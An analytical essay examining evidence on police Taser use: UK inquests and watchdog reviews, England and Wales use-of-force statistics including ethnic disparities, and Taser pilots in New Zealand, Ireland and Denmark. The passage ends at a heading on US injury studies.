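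Three days after the verdict, Basu said he would ask the surgeon general, together with the Home Office, to refer the medical evidence to an independent body, which would decide whether the official advice on the Taser's safety needed to change. He promised that its conclusions would be published. SACMILL, the government's medical committee, delivered a report on less-lethal weapons that December. When Lord Beecham asked in September 2016 whether ministers would publish it, Baroness Williams replied that it was "never intended as a public report". She added that Basu had sent the key conclusions to all forces in England and Wales (UKPOL, *Lord Beecham*, 2016). She did not mention Begley, but the police and the Home Office had requested the report, and the timing suggests that it was the review Basu had promised. Its conclusions on the safety advice were therefore not made public.

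The nearest public substitute is SACMILL's *Statement on the Medical Implications of Use of the TASER X2* (2016, amended that October). It counted 17 deaths since 2003 in incidents where police discharged a Taser, out of more than 13,000 discharges. Official findings identified the discharge as a cause or contributory factor in two of these deaths, both in 2013. One matches Begley's case, and in the other the discharge ignited petrol. The cause of five more deaths was still undetermined. SACMILL still judged that the new X2 model's medical risks were those expected of a less-lethal weapon. The committee evidently did not treat Begley's death as a reason to advise against Tasers altogether, but the statement does not show whether the earlier report recommended changes to the safety advice.

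In 2020 another coroner asked for a safety review of Tasers after the inquest into the death of Marc Cole, who died in Cornwall in 2017 after police discharged a Taser at him three times. The jury found that the Taser had "more than a trivial impact" on his cardiac arrest. The coroner said that a lack of independent data on multiple discharges might have left police advice and training deficient (Thompson, 2020, *Coroner calls for review of ‘lethality’ of Tasers*).

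### The review of 101 investigations

The watchdog began reviewing its own Taser cases after several incidents in early 2020 involving Black men and people with mental health problems. The IOPC's *Review of IOPC cases involving the use of Taser 2015–2020* (2021) covers 101 independent investigations that started and finished within five years. In these cases, police used a Taser on 108 people and discharged it at 94 of them.

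In just under a third of the cases, the IOPC found that officers may have missed chances to calm the situation by talking or negotiating. Almost a quarter raised concerns that officers had used the Taser to make someone comply with instructions, and in 14 the officers had not adequately considered the danger of the place or circumstances. Eight incidents involved a continuous discharge of more than 20 seconds. Twenty-six investigations led to a referral to prosecutors or a finding that an officer had a case to answer. However, officers or others had described 90 of the 108 people as aggressive, violent or resistant, and just over a third had a weapon.

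The review also found that, among people who had a Taser discharged at them, 60 per cent of Black people faced a continuous discharge of more than five seconds, compared with 29 per cent of white people. The 60 per cent is probably a share of about 20 people or fewer, because about 24 of the 108 people in the sample were Black and they were less likely than the white people to face a discharge.

The way cases reached the IOPC is a more serious problem than the small numbers. Suppose officers prolonged discharges equally often for Black and white people, and the IOPC was equally likely to investigate an ordinary discharge on either. The same gap would still appear if the IOPC were about 3.7 times as likely to investigate a prolonged discharge when the person was Black. Some difference is plausible, because official guidance encourages forces to refer cases that could affect the confidence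 of particular communities. But a nearly fourfold difference would be large, so the finding is a good reason to look for a real disparity. Tasers log the length of each discharge, so researchers could compare all discharges instead of relying on investigated cases. The IOPC asked the police chiefs to include prolonged and repeated discharges in independent research on race and Taser use.

Lucy D'Orsi, by then the police chiefs' lead on less-lethal weapons, called the review vague and short of evidence. In a reply quoted in *IOPC and NPCC clash over review of Taser cases* (Thompson, 2021), she pointed out that the 101 cases were only about 0.1 per cent of the 94,045 Taser uses in the same period. She also said that the IOPC had not engaged with the police or attended a Taser training course. The Police Federation (2021) complained that nobody had consulted its 130,000 members. The IOPC replied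 that it had consulted widely, including within policing, and had shared an early draft.

D'Orsi's percentage is correct, but a sample can be useful even if it covers only a small share of uses. A random sample of 101 uses could estimate a failure rate of 30 per cent to within about nine percentage points either way. But the IOPC investigates the most serious and sensitive cases, as it acknowledged in the review. Tasers were discharged in fewer than 12 per cent of uses nationally, but at 87 per cent of the people in the review. The review therefore does not show that officers miss a chance to calm things down in a third of all Taser incidents.

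A selected sample can reveal kinds of failure that training or guidance could prevent, even if it doesn't show how common they are across all Taser incidents. In 2008 the IPCC reported that most Taser complaints concerned drive-stuns. By 2014 police trainers no longer taught the technique, but some officers still used it, and the IPCC warned that the pain had sometimes provoked more resistance instead of compliance. In 2019/20 officers recorded only 41 drive-stuns in about 32,000 uses, but that count leaves out any drive-stun by an officer who also fired the probes in the same incident, because the statistics record only each officer's highest level of use.

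### Discharges on children

Only six of the people in the 101 investigations were under 18. In 2019/20 alone, officers recorded about 2,800 Taser uses on children, including 134 discharges. Under police guidance, forces were already supposed to "strongly consider" referring the use of a Taser on a child in a high-profile or exceptional case, and the IOPC questioned whether they were doing so. D'Orsi said referral could become automatic for any use on a child, although she doubted whether officers in a violent situation could tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

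The watchdog asked for less in a statement that April, requesting that from 1 May forces refer every discharge on a child that had led to a complaint or to signs of misconduct (IOPC, 2022). It wanted to learn more about the circumstances and why officers had thought the discharge necessary. After six months it would decide whether referral should become compulsory for all discharges on children, which would require a change in the law.

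The IOPC (2023) reviewed 40 incidents and decided against changing the criteria. It reasoned that forces already had to refer the most serious cases, including deaths, serious injuries and cases with a complaint or a conduct concern. Forces could refer others voluntarily, and the IOPC could investigate without a referral if it had concerns about an officer's conduct. The police chiefs were also introducing guidance and technology so that forces could immediately review any Taser use on a child.

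The 40 incidents give some reason to doubt that decision. Eighteen of the children were unarmed, and in 17 incidents officers discharged the Taser to prevent an escape. If a child shot while running away has only minor wounds and does not complain, the case may stay within the force unless someone there recognises a problem. The IOPC was under pressure, with more than 6,200 referrals of all kinds in 2022/23 and a reduced budget, according to its *Oversight Newsletter* (2023). But it did not give workload as a reason for the decision, and the 123 discharges on children recorded in 2020/21 would have added only about 2 per cent to that total.

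The 40 incidents may also be an incomplete count. The 2022 request covered only discharges with a complaint or conduct concern, but the 2023 statement described it as covering every discharge on a child. At the rate recorded in 2020/21, about 60 would be expected in six months. The two counts may differ because discharges became rarer, because the national figures count each officer's report separately, or because some cases never reached the review.

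## National use-of-force statistics in England and Wales since 2017

The watchdog sees only a small and unusual selection of Taser cases, but since April 2017 police forces throughout the UK have had to record every use of force, from handcuffs to guns. This duty followed a review that the Home Secretary commissioned in 2014 from David Shaw, then chief constable of West Mercia. Forces in England and Wales send their records to the Home Office, which publishes national figures every year.

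### What counts as one report

According to the Home Office user guide, each officer files a separate report for each person, so three officers who hold one man on the ground file three reports. A report can list several tactics, but the national figures include only the highest category of CED use from each report.

Other countries may count uses of force differently. In Northern Ireland, an officer who aims a gun at three people is recorded as using force once, according to PSNI's *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026). In England and Wales, the same officer would file three reports.

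Recording practice varies within England and Wales. Each force chooses its own recording system and trains its officers to use it, and officers can decide whether a long incident needs one report or several. The figures also exclude force used at designated public order events, where officers may use force on many people without arresting them.

Before 2017 the Home Office collected Taser figures separately, by calendar year. Forces then moved their Taser records into wider use-of-force systems, and the Home Office advises against comparing the two series. This makes it hard to interpret the fall in the share of uses in which officers discharged the Taser, from about 20 per cent in 2013 to 8 per cent in the year to March 2025. Officers may have become more restrained, but they may also have become more likely to report incidents in which they only drew the device.

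### The figures for the year to March 2025

These counts come from the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025).

| | Reports | Share of CED reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any CED use | 33,421 | 100% |
| Not discharged | 30,262 | 90.5% |
| Discharged | 2,557 | 7.7% |
| Type of use missing | 602 | 1.8% |

Officers discharged a CED about seven times a day. They fired more than once in 22 per cent of the discharge reports, and in 10 per cent they extended the current beyond the standard five seconds.

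A few of these counts may have changed slightly, because in June 2026 the Home Office issued *Police use of force statistics, April 2024 to March 2025 (second edition)* after Derbyshire Police corrected its data. The correction removed two reports from the total for all types of force and altered some of the recorded tactics. The Home Office scheduled *Police use of force statistics, April 2025 to March 2026* for October or November 2026. On 31 October, StopWatch UK (2026) announced "use of force UP" in *October 2026*, a newsletter on disproportionate policing. Taser use may not have risen too, since in the previous year total use of force rose but Taser use did not.

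### What "92 per cent not discharged" leaves out

In 92 per cent of the reports that stated the type of use, officers did not discharge the CED. Even if they discharged it in all 602 cases where the report did not state the type of use, the discharge rate would rise only to 9.5 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the percentage counts reports, not people. If three officers aim Tasers at one man and one of them fires, two-thirds of the reports are recorded as "not discharged", although the man was shot. Across all types of force, the Home Office estimates that there are about 73 people for every 100 reports. If that ratio held for Tasers, and no two officers fired at the same person, officers would have fired at or drive-stunned about 10.5 per cent of the people they used a Taser on. The true share could be higher if Taser incidents involve more officers than average.

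The percentage also does not distinguish single discharges from repeated or extended ones. Some reports recorded both repeated firings and an extended discharge, so the share with at least one of the two is between 22 and 32 per cent. Some officers presumably fired again because the first shot missed, so a second firing does not always mean a second shock. Reports of repeated firings rose from 530 to 561 in a year while discharges fell by 100. The rise is worth watching, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and forces have recorded this detail only since April 2023.

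"Not discharged" also does not mean that the threat worked. An officer might aim the Taser's red laser dot at someone, then use a baton instead. Being threatened with a Taser may itself be frightening, even if it is never fired. Nine of the reports without a discharge involved children under 11.

The percentage of CED reports that involved a discharge was much higher for people with a recorded mental health condition. They accounted for 22 per cent of all use-of-force reports, 24 per cent of CED reports and 35 per cent of discharges. Officers who used a Taser in some way therefore discharged it in about 11 per cent of reports on people with such a condition and about 6.5 per cent of the rest. One possible reason is that a warning works less well on someone in a crisis, particularly someone threatening to harm themselves. Some of the difference may also arise because a doctor examines people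 after a discharge, so officers learn more about their health.

Police could make discharges look much rarer by choosing a different denominator. In reports where an officer used force and had a CED readily available, the officer discharged it 0.9 per cent of the time. This is a reasonable measure of how often officers with a CED choose to fire it rather than use other force, but it still leaves out every encounter that ended without force.

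Total Taser use can stay stable while officers change how they use the weapon, so someone looking only at the total would not know to check for a change. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2026) reports 777 uses in the year to March 2026, compared with 781 a year earlier, while firings rose from 43 to 56. With numbers this small, the increase in firings could easily be chance.

### Ethnicity and the choice of denominator

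Per head of population in the 2021 census, officers used CEDs on Black people at 4.5 times the rate for white people, and discharged them at 3.6 times the rate. But the share of CED use reports that involved a discharge was slightly lower for Black people (345 of 5,225, or 6.6 per cent) than for white people (1,931 of 23,554, or 8.2 per cent).

These findings are consistent, because discharges per resident equal uses per resident multiplied by discharges per use. The ratio for discharges should therefore be:

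4.5 × (6.6 ÷ 8.2) ≈ 3.6

The difference between 6.6 and 8.2 per cent is probably not due to chance. If the reports were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would put the discharge rate for Black people 10 to 28 per cent below the rate for white people. The actual interval is somewhat wider, because several officers may report on the same incident.

The disparity in discharges must therefore arise before officers decide whether to fire. Using all reports of force as another denominator helps to show at what stage it arises.

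| Measure | Black people | White people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of any force per resident | – | – | 3.0 |
| Share of force reports that include a CED | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| Share of CED reports with a discharge | 6.6% | 8.2% | 0.8 |

Multiplying the unrounded ratios gives about 3.5 instead of 3.6, because the Home Office rounds its figures and leaves British Transport Police out of the rates per resident. Most of the disparity is already present in whom the police encounter and use any force on, and the decision to draw a Taser rather than rely on other force adds less.

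Weapons might explain that smaller amount. Officers recorded possession of a weapon as a factor in 22 per cent of force reports on Black people and 12 per cent of those on white people. Across all ethnic groups, the published percentages imply that officers used a CED in roughly 20 per cent of reports with a recorded weapon and 1.7 per cent of the others. If those two rates applied to every group, CEDs would appear in about 5.6 per cent of force reports on Black people and 3.8 per cent of those on white people, compared with actual figures of 5.6 and 3.9 per cent.

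In the recorded data, weapons account for the whole difference at this stage. But the officer who drew the Taser also fills in the form. If officers are quicker to believe that a Black man has a knife, and record a weapon on that basis, adjusting for recorded weapons will hide that bias.

The lower discharge rate for Black people is also difficult to interpret. Officers may be more careful with Black people, but bias could also lower the rate. If officers draw the Taser on Black people in minor confrontations where they would leave it holstered for a white person, few of those extra draws would end in a discharge. About 1,000 extra draws among the 5,225 reports would be enough to produce the whole gap. The gap could also appear without any bias, for example if more officers attended the incidents involving Black people and each filed a report.

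Rates per resident have a different weakness: they do not account for how often the police meet people from each group. Black people make up 4 per cent of the population and 13 per cent of the people police stop and search. Dividing by stops instead of residents would shrink the disparity considerably, but officers decide whom to stop, and bias in those decisions would inflate the denominator and make the later use of force look fair.

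Resident populations can mislead in smaller ways too:

- **Visitors and repeat encounters.** Cumbria has 1,194 Black residents and 234 reports of force on Black people, a rate of 196 per 1,000. Some of those reports may concern people who live elsewhere, or the same person several times.
- **Age and sex.** Young men experience more force than other people, so a younger population would have a higher rate. This does not explain the Taser disparity, however, because among men aged 18 to 34 it is slightly larger, at 4.9.
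- **Geography.** For all types of force, the ratio is 3.5 in London and 3.4 elsewhere, yet only 3.0 for England and Wales as a whole. The national ratio is lower because Black people are much more likely to live in London, where police report less force per resident. When StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* gives a national ratio of roughly 3.5, it is close to both regional figures but above the official combined one.

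Neither denominator is enough to determine whether officers are biased. The rate per resident reflects policing decisions together with everything that brings people into contact with the police, while the rate per use covers only incidents in which an officer decided to draw the Taser. A better test would compare similar confrontations, perhaps using body-worn video, and include those in which the officer did not draw it.

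### Injuries and the number of people

Officers recorded an injury to the person they used force on in 41,156 reports, or 5 per cent. They said that 20,013 of these injuries happened while they were using force and 7,596 at some other time, and did not say when the rest happened. Where they also recorded severity, they classed 309 injuries as severe, a category similar to the "serious injury" that forces must refer to the IOPC.

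The published figures do not show how many of the 309 severe injuries Tasers caused, because one report can cover several tactics. A report of a broken wrist, for example, may list a Taser, a baton and a struggle on the ground. The Home Office did not ask for a separate report on each tactic because it wanted to limit paperwork. That is understandable with more than 800,000 reports a year, but nobody can calculate an injury rate per Taser discharge from the national data. The older Taser forms that DOMILL read recorded where the probes had landed and what injuries followed.

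The count of severe injuries could also be too high or too low. Officers, who are not doctors, judge the severity, and they left it out for more than 3,600 injuries that occurred during the use of force. Two officers may also report the same fracture, so that it is counted twice. The question changed in 2024–25 to separate injuries during the use of force from others, so a fall in recorded injuries from force that year could reflect the improved form rather than fewer injuries.

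The number of people is uncertain for a similar reason. Only 315,827 reports, or 39 per cent, had good enough data for the Home Office to estimate how many people they covered, which it put at 230,462. If the other reports were similar, police used force on roughly 590,000 people over the year. But the usable reports may come disproportionately from police forces with better recording systems, and those forces may also differ in how many officers they send to an incident.

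### Better recording or more force

Reports of all types of force rose by 9 per cent to 812,449 in the year to March 2025. Police Professional's *Police use of force tops 800,000 reports for first time* (2026) attributes part of the rise to better recording.

There is good evidence for that explanation. Police forces told the Home Office that they had improved their recording of common tactics such as restraint, and data from individual forces supported this. CED reports fell by 57, or 0.2 per cent. Officers had been reporting Taser use for years before 2017, and they are probably less likely to forget drawing a Taser than handcuffing someone who cooperates. If officers had generally become more forceful, one might expect Taser use to have risen too.

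This does not rule out a real increase in other kinds of force. Arrests rose by 5 per cent, and police often use force when they arrest someone. If force had grown in line with arrests, better recording and other factors would account for the remaining growth of about 3.5 per cent. The year before, when tactics rose by 8 per cent, the Home Office had also cited better recording in *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2024). It may well have been right both times, but without an estimate of how many uses officers still fail to report, the same explanation could fit almost any increase.

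Better recording also exaggerated the increases for individual ethnic groups. Reports with no ethnicity fell from 26,914 to 7,414 as officers filled in more of their forms. Reports of force rose for every ethnic group, by 84,553 in total, but 19,500 of that increase offset the fall in reports with no ethnicity.

The Taser figures are hardest to interpret in the early years of the system. Taser reports doubled between the years to March 2018 and March 2021, an increase of 17,503, and have stayed roughly level since. The Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more available devices and better recording, without saying how much each contributed. More officers and devices would mean that more people faced a Taser, but better recording would raise the count even if actual use had not changed.

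## Pilots in New Zealand, Ireland and Denmark

A pilot should produce clearer figures than a national rollout because the police know how many officers they have trained and can require reports from the first day. New Zealand, Ireland and Denmark have run Taser pilots with ordinary frontline officers.

### New Zealand's year-long trial

Frontline officers in four New Zealand police districts, three in the Auckland area and one around Wellington, tried the Taser X26 from 1 September 2006 to 1 September 2007. The police published short summaries of the incidents on their website during the trial. New Zealand Police's *Taser Update # 7* (2007) reported a total of 100 incidents and 15 discharges by 25 May.

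In the 15 most recent summaries, the word "incident" covered a wide range of events. In Porirua, officers searching a house for a wanted person kept their laser sights on the people inside until the search was finished, and this counted as one incident. In Auckland, an officer fired at a woman who was pushing two knives into her stomach. The probes missed, but she threw the knives aside. The case counted as a discharge because the officer had fired, although nobody received a shock. In Avondale, a man who had been drinking and taking drugs kept advancing after an officer presented the Taser, and another officer put him on the ground by hand. The totals do not separate that case from those in which the person surrendered when they saw the Taser.

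### Did 40 per cent of incidents break the rules?

A group that had monitored the trial said in its own report, published in December 2007, that at least 40 per cent of incidents between September 2006 and March 2007 had breached the trial's standard operating procedures (Campaign Against the Taser, *CATT releases report on Taser Trial*, 2007).

Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Act now* (2007) explains how the campaigners reached this figure. The procedures allowed officers to use the Taser only in situations at or above the "assaultive range" on the police scale of threats. The campaigners counted the deployments below that range, using police media releases and incident reports, press coverage, and accounts from people who had faced the Taser. They thought the true figure might be higher, because some reports made them doubt that officers had classified the situation correctly.

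The campaigners counted presenting the Taser and laser painting (the local term for red-dotting) as deployments, so in many of the breaches the officer must have drawn the weapon too early but not fired it. The police figures imply about 85 incidents by 10 April, including 12 or 13 discharges. Forty per cent of 85 is 34, so even if every discharge broke the rules, about 20 of the breaches involved no discharge. Drawing a Taser too early still matters if the rules forbid it, but someone who hears "40 per cent in breach" may well think that 40 per cent of shocks broke the rules.

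Some cases were more serious. In at least two, officers used the Taser to make someone comply, which the procedures prohibited, and shocked the person again while they were on the ground. On 1 October 2006 an officer deployed the Taser five times and repeatedly missed the man he was aiming at. He hit the man's 16-year-old son, shocked himself while reloading, then pepper-sprayed the man's daughter. None of this was in the police incident report, and the *New Zealand Herald* revealed it six weeks later.

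The police had withheld most of the content of the incident reports, saying this protected the identities of officers and members of the public. The campaigners said they had never asked for identifying details, and complained to the Chief Ombudsman, Beverley Wakem. She compared the website summaries with officers' full accounts. Her decision, quoted in Campaign Against the Taser's *Call for Police to release “sanitised” Taser info* (2008), found that many of the summaries were so brief that they had the effect of "sanitising" the originals. The police argued that publishing the summaries had already served the public interest, but Wakem disagreed. The police had run the trial, written the summaries and refused to release the raw data, so there did not appear to have been any external review, and she recommended that they release the information.

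In their argument about openness, the police did not address whether 40 per cent of incidents had broken the rules. The campaigners got that figure from their reading of incomplete records. The police held fuller records that could have confirmed or refuted it.

Peace Movement Aotearoa also reported a concern from New Zealand's College of Mental Health Nurses that officers had fired the Taser in 50 per cent of mental health emergencies but in only 11 per cent of incidents that could be called criminal. If the overall share was still about 15 per cent, mental health emergencies made up only around a tenth of incidents, so the 50 per cent probably comes from about a dozen cases. But the difference is in the same direction as in England and Wales, where there were far more cases.

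### Cameras and wider use

In August 2008 the police commissioner, Howard Broad, decided to bring the Taser back. According to New Zealand Police's *Tasers Being Reintroduced To Trial Districts* (2008), the reintroduction began with selected members of the Armed Offenders Squad in Auckland and Wellington, and selected general duties officers in the trial districts were to begin training in February 2009.

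The police also changed the conditions. Each Taser now had a camera that recorded sound and video, and officers had to complete additional reports on its use. They could not carry the weapon routinely and needed a supervisor's permission before taking it to an incident. The camera was a sensible response to cases like the one in October 2006, because footage can show a missed shot that an officer leaves out of the report. It is less likely to show whether the officer needed to draw the Taser, which was the issue in most of the alleged breaches.

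The police said that Broad had relied on an "independently reviewed" evaluation of the trial and on experience overseas, particularly in the UK. This may not contradict Wakem, since the review may have taken place after she wrote, or the reviewer may not have seen the raw incident reports. But a review done without those reports could not have found an incident that they described wrongly.

The Taser later spread beyond the trial districts. New Zealand Police's list of publications, *Tactical Options Research Reports*, includes a 2010 study of the national rollout and a series of half-yearly and annual Taser reports. From 2013 the series also covered other kinds of force, from handcuffs to firearms. Regular reporting therefore continued long after the trial, which is a real achievement because the force could easily have stopped once it had made its decision.

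### Ireland's pilot for uniformed officers

Specialist armed units of Ireland's national police, An Garda Síochána, have had Tasers since 2007. On 18 December 2025 the force extended them to 128 uniformed officers at three stations in Dublin and one in Waterford. According to An Garda Síochána (2025), these officers had completed a three-day course and could carry a Taser only while wearing a body camera. The force promised a "rigorous evaluation" before any decision on a wider rollout.

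The Journal's *Every use of new tasers by gardaí will have to be reported* says officers must consider talking, physical control and pepper spray before using the Taser, which the force ranks alongside a baton strike. Sources told the outlet that uniformed officers must wait for an armed colleague if someone has a knife. The nearest armed support unit to Waterford is an hour's drive away in Wexford.

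The pilot was meant to last six months. In June 2026 An Garda Síochána (2026) extended it to the end of the year, by which time it had trained 167 officers and recorded 15 uses. The force said it needed more data for its final decision. On 25 July it added a station in Limerick, bringing the number of trained officers to 200. The day before, An Garda Síochána (2026) had published these totals:

| Highest level of use | By 14 June | By 24 July |
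|---|---|---|
| Drawn and armed | 5 | 6 |
| Laser-painted | 7 | 7 |
| Arced as a warning | 0 | 1 |
| Discharged | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 18 |

The force reported no serious injuries to officers or to the people they faced. This is very little evidence about the risk of a shock, because there were only four discharges. The exact version of the rule of three can exclude only a risk of serious injury above 53 per cent per discharge.

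The police have not been consistent about which Taser uses they report to the ombudsman, Fiosrú. At the launch they said they would notify it of "any use" of a Taser. The Journal's headline also refers to every use, but its opening sentence describes officers who point the laser at someone and discharge the device. In June and July the force said only that it had referred all discharges, in line with its policy.

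The force clearly reports discharges to Fiosrú, but it is unclear whether it reported the other 14 uses. It may notify the ombudsman of every use and formally refer only the discharges, which would make all these statements compatible. Or it may have meant only discharges when it promised to report "any use", which would be a much weaker safeguard against officers who point a Taser at someone without good reason.

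### Denmark's trial and early decision

Denmark began its trial of the Taser 10 on 1 December 2024 in three police districts: Copenhagen's western suburbs, North Jutland, and South Zealand with Lolland-Falster. About 230 officers took part. By late September 2026 they had used the weapon 325 times, according to B.T.'s news report *Efter to års forsøg* (2026). They fired it at people 115 times and only drew it in the other 210 cases. One person suffered a serious eye injury, although the police said nobody had fired at the eyes.

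Of the three pilots, Denmark's had the clearest question. In March 2024 the national police said the trial would examine whether Tasers could reduce how often officers had to use their service pistols, for example with mentally ill people. The statement appears in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 702 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2024), the justice minister's reply to a parliamentary committee. The results would help the government decide whether to adopt the weapon permanently, and under what rules.

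Sydsjællands og Lolland-Falsters Politi's *Referat af kredsrådsmødet den 10. december 2024* (2024) records a police officer telling local mayors that officers could use the Taser under the same criteria as a baton or pepper spray. Many of the 325 uses may therefore have replaced a baton, pepper spray or more talking rather than a pistol. Peter Olesen Dahl, a senior officer on the trial's steering group, told B.T. that the Taser was often an alternative to drawing a pistol. He may be right, but his claim relies on officers' judgements about what they would otherwise have done, as did PwC's evaluation of the first British trial.

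The national figures are also inconclusive. Rigspolitiet's *Årsrapport om politiets magtanvendelse 2025*, the national police's annual report on force, records a rise in firearm reports from 332 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, the first full year of the trial. Baton reports fell from 221 to 177, continuing a decline that began before the trial. But the trial involved only 230 officers in three districts, too few to change the national totals much. A better test would compare firearm reports in the trial districts with those elsewhere, before and after December 2024. Shootings are too rare for this comparison, so it could measure only how often officers drew or threatened to use their pistols. Only six of the 387 reports involved shots at people, and two of those concerned the same incident.

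The government decided on national rollout before the police had published their evaluation, which they expected to release at the end of 2026. The Taser will be a pool weapon that certain groups of officers can take out in some situations, not a personal issue like the baton and pistol. *A Doctor After Every Stun Gun Shock?* (Teige, 2026) reported that on 18 November the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, introduced a bill to allow this. Dahl thought it might be a couple of years before the remaining districts could start, which leaves time for the evaluation to influence the training and detailed rules, though not the main decision.

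The trial produced medical evidence that the British forms often lacked. Teige reported that a doctor had to examine everyone immediately after they were hit by a Taser, though the South Zealand police had described this as an offer of an examination in an emergency department. The examinations were partly meant to collect health data, and forensic scientists at the University of Copenhagen were helping the police assess the medical effects. If officers elsewhere in Denmark do not have to arrange these examinations, the police will know less about injuries as the number of discharges grows.

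### Why the discharge shares are unsafe to rank

| | New Zealand | Ireland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period counted | Sept 2006 – May 2007 | Dec 2025 – July 2026 | Dec 2024 – Sept 2026 |
| Uses | 100 | 18 | 325 |
| Discharges | 15 | 4 | 115 |
| Discharge share | 15% | 22% | 35% |
| 95% range for the share | 9–24% | 6–48% | 30–41% |
| Uses per officer-year | – | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |

The share of Taser uses in which officers fired was highest in Denmark, lower in New Zealand and lowest in Britain, at about 8 per cent, but this ranking does not necessarily reflect officers' restraint. The Irish figure, four discharges in 18 uses, is too imprecise to rank, because the true share could be as low as New Zealand's or as high as Denmark's. The difference between New Zealand and Denmark is too large to be chance, but it could have several causes besides officers' readiness to fire.

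One difference is what each country counts. New Zealand counted incidents, whereas England and Wales count officers' reports. Danish officers may also each file a report, unless they are acting under a commander, who files one for all of them. In 2025, this produced 387 firearms reports from 293 incidents.

The discharge share also depends on how reliably officers report the times they only drew the weapon. Suppose Danish officers had drawn the Taser without firing 420 times and reported only half of them. The true discharge share would then be 115 out of 535, or 21 per cent, within New Zealand's range. Danish police could check this, because the Taser 10 logs when an officer draws it as well as when they fire.

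The weapons and the officers' duties also differed. The Taser 10 can reach 13.7 metres, while The Journal gives the Irish X26P an effective range of about 2 to 6 metres. An officer with a Taser 10 can therefore fire at someone whom an Irish officer would have to approach first. But the Taser 10 also emits a loud tone and a strobe light, and Dahl said the sound alone made some people stop resisting. Irish officers were supposed to leave knives to armed colleagues, while the Danish police valued the Taser partly because it let them stop someone running at them with a knife from more than ten metres away. A force that uses the weapon in more dangerous situations may discharge it in a larger share of cases even if its officers are just as patient.

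Uses per officer-year measure how often an officer with a Taser uses it at all. In Ireland, between 128 and 167 officers carried Tasers for about seven months. That comes to between 76 and 100 officer-years, with roughly one use per officer every five years. If about 230 Danish officers took part throughout, they accumulated about 420 officer-years, with about four uses per officer every five years. New Zealand's update gave the number of incidents but not the number of officers carrying Tasers, so the rate can't be calculated from it.

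The fourfold gap between Denmark and Ireland may reflect officers' assignments more than their temperament. Officer-years include holidays, desk work and, where officers share devices, shifts without a Taser. Hours on patrol with a Taser would measure exposure better, and emergency calls attended with one might be better still.

### What result would have stopped a pilot?

A pilot can test whether police should adopt a weapon only if some result would lead them to reject it. None of the three forces appears to have published in advance what that result would be.

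Denmark came closest to setting a rule for stopping its trial. Before the trial began, the national police said they would monitor it continuously so they could make changes quickly, for instance if a Taser seriously injured someone. But they did not say what they would change or how many injuries would lead them to stop. The three districts kept using Tasers after the eye injury. That may have been reasonable, since one serious injury in 115 firings is 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to nearly 5 per cent. But without a threshold, it is hard to tell whether the police judged the risk acceptable or had never seriously considered stopping.

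It would be harder for the Irish pilot to fail. Deputy Commissioner Paul Cleary said that a key measure of success was to de-escalate and avoid harm, "not the number of times a device is discharged". Avoiding harm is the right aim, but the force treats cases in which officers drew the Taser and the person gave in as evidence of de-escalation, although some of these people might have given in anyway. If someone does not give in and an officer fires, the force can still say that the Taser prevented something worse. By June, six months before the extended pilot was due to finish, the police were already calling the weapon "successful at de-escalating volatile and violent incidents". A fairer test would compare injuries, baton strikes and pepper spray use at the pilot stations with those at similar stations without Tasers, and would need far more than 18 Taser uses.

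In New Zealand, the people running the trial had made it fairly plain that they wanted it to succeed. Peace Movement Aotearoa reported that Broad warned in October 2006 of "strong forces" that wanted police to carry guns if the trial failed. He later conceded that these words were inappropriate. The Auckland District Law Society objected that the police were conducting the trial, reporting on it and deciding its outcome. A police force in that position is likely to respond to a broken rule by improving its instructions, and much less likely to give up the weapon, though this doesn't mean that the decision was wrong. New Zealand's police did write new instructions based on the trial's findings.

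Police could reply that a pilot is often meant to find out how to use a weapon already accepted in principle. That is a legitimate purpose, and New Zealand's cameras show that a pilot can lead to useful changes even if nobody expects it to end in rejection. But the Danish police had told parliament that their trial would help decide whether to adopt the Taser at all, and the Irish police promised an evaluation before any decision on wider use.

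New Zealand made it practical to reject Tasers after the trial. The trial ended in September 2007, and the police did not begin to reintroduce Tasers until December 2008, so the commissioner had to make a new decision to bring them back. In Denmark, the three districts are keeping their Tasers until the national rollout is settled. Irish officers also kept theirs when the original six months ran out, so ending either pilot would mean taking Tasers away from officers who have become used to carrying them.

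## Injuries and deaths: American records and a London experiment

Police in the United States could carry Tasers without first running a pilot or getting national approval. Each agency decided whether to buy them, who would carry them and when officers could fire. By spring 2010, more than 12,000 agencies had bought conducted energy devices (CEDs), the class of weapon that includes Tasers, and had issued about 260,000 to officers. These figures come from *Study of Deaths Following Electro Muscular Disruption* (2011), a report by a panel of doctors for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice.

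The agencies' rules varied widely. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (2011) summarises a survey of more than 500 agencies. Most gave officers four or six hours of CED training, compared with the 18 hours that the College of Policing now requires. Six in ten allowed officers to use a CED on someone who tensed and pulled away during handcuffing, and almost three-quarters allowed it on someone running away. Only 23 per cent banned its use outright on people already in handcuffs.

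American agencies can still adopt a new electrical weapon quickly. On 10 August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a plan to buy electric shock gloves for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Human Rights Watch's *US ICE to Deploy Dangerous ‘Electric Shock Gloves’* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE awards $16.7M contract to buy 6,000 pairs of gloves* (2026) reported that ICE awarded the contract on 27 August. The gloves work by contact with bare skin, somewhat like a drive-stun.

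ICE said the gloves would help agents calm situations without "higher levels of force", according to PBS's *'A perfect tool for abuse.'* (2026). Some senators objected because of public concern about how ICE agents use force. Axios' *ICE inks $16.7M shock-glove deal despite senators' concerns* (2026) noted that the manufacturer's own guide rules out using the gloves as punishment or against verbal defiance. The 17 days between the announcement and the contract left no time for a pilot. ICE may have tested the gloves earlier, but 6,000 pairs is too many for a trial. The British watchdog had warned that drive-stuns sometimes provoked more resistance, and a pilot could have checked whether the pain makes people comply.

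### What the injury studies compared

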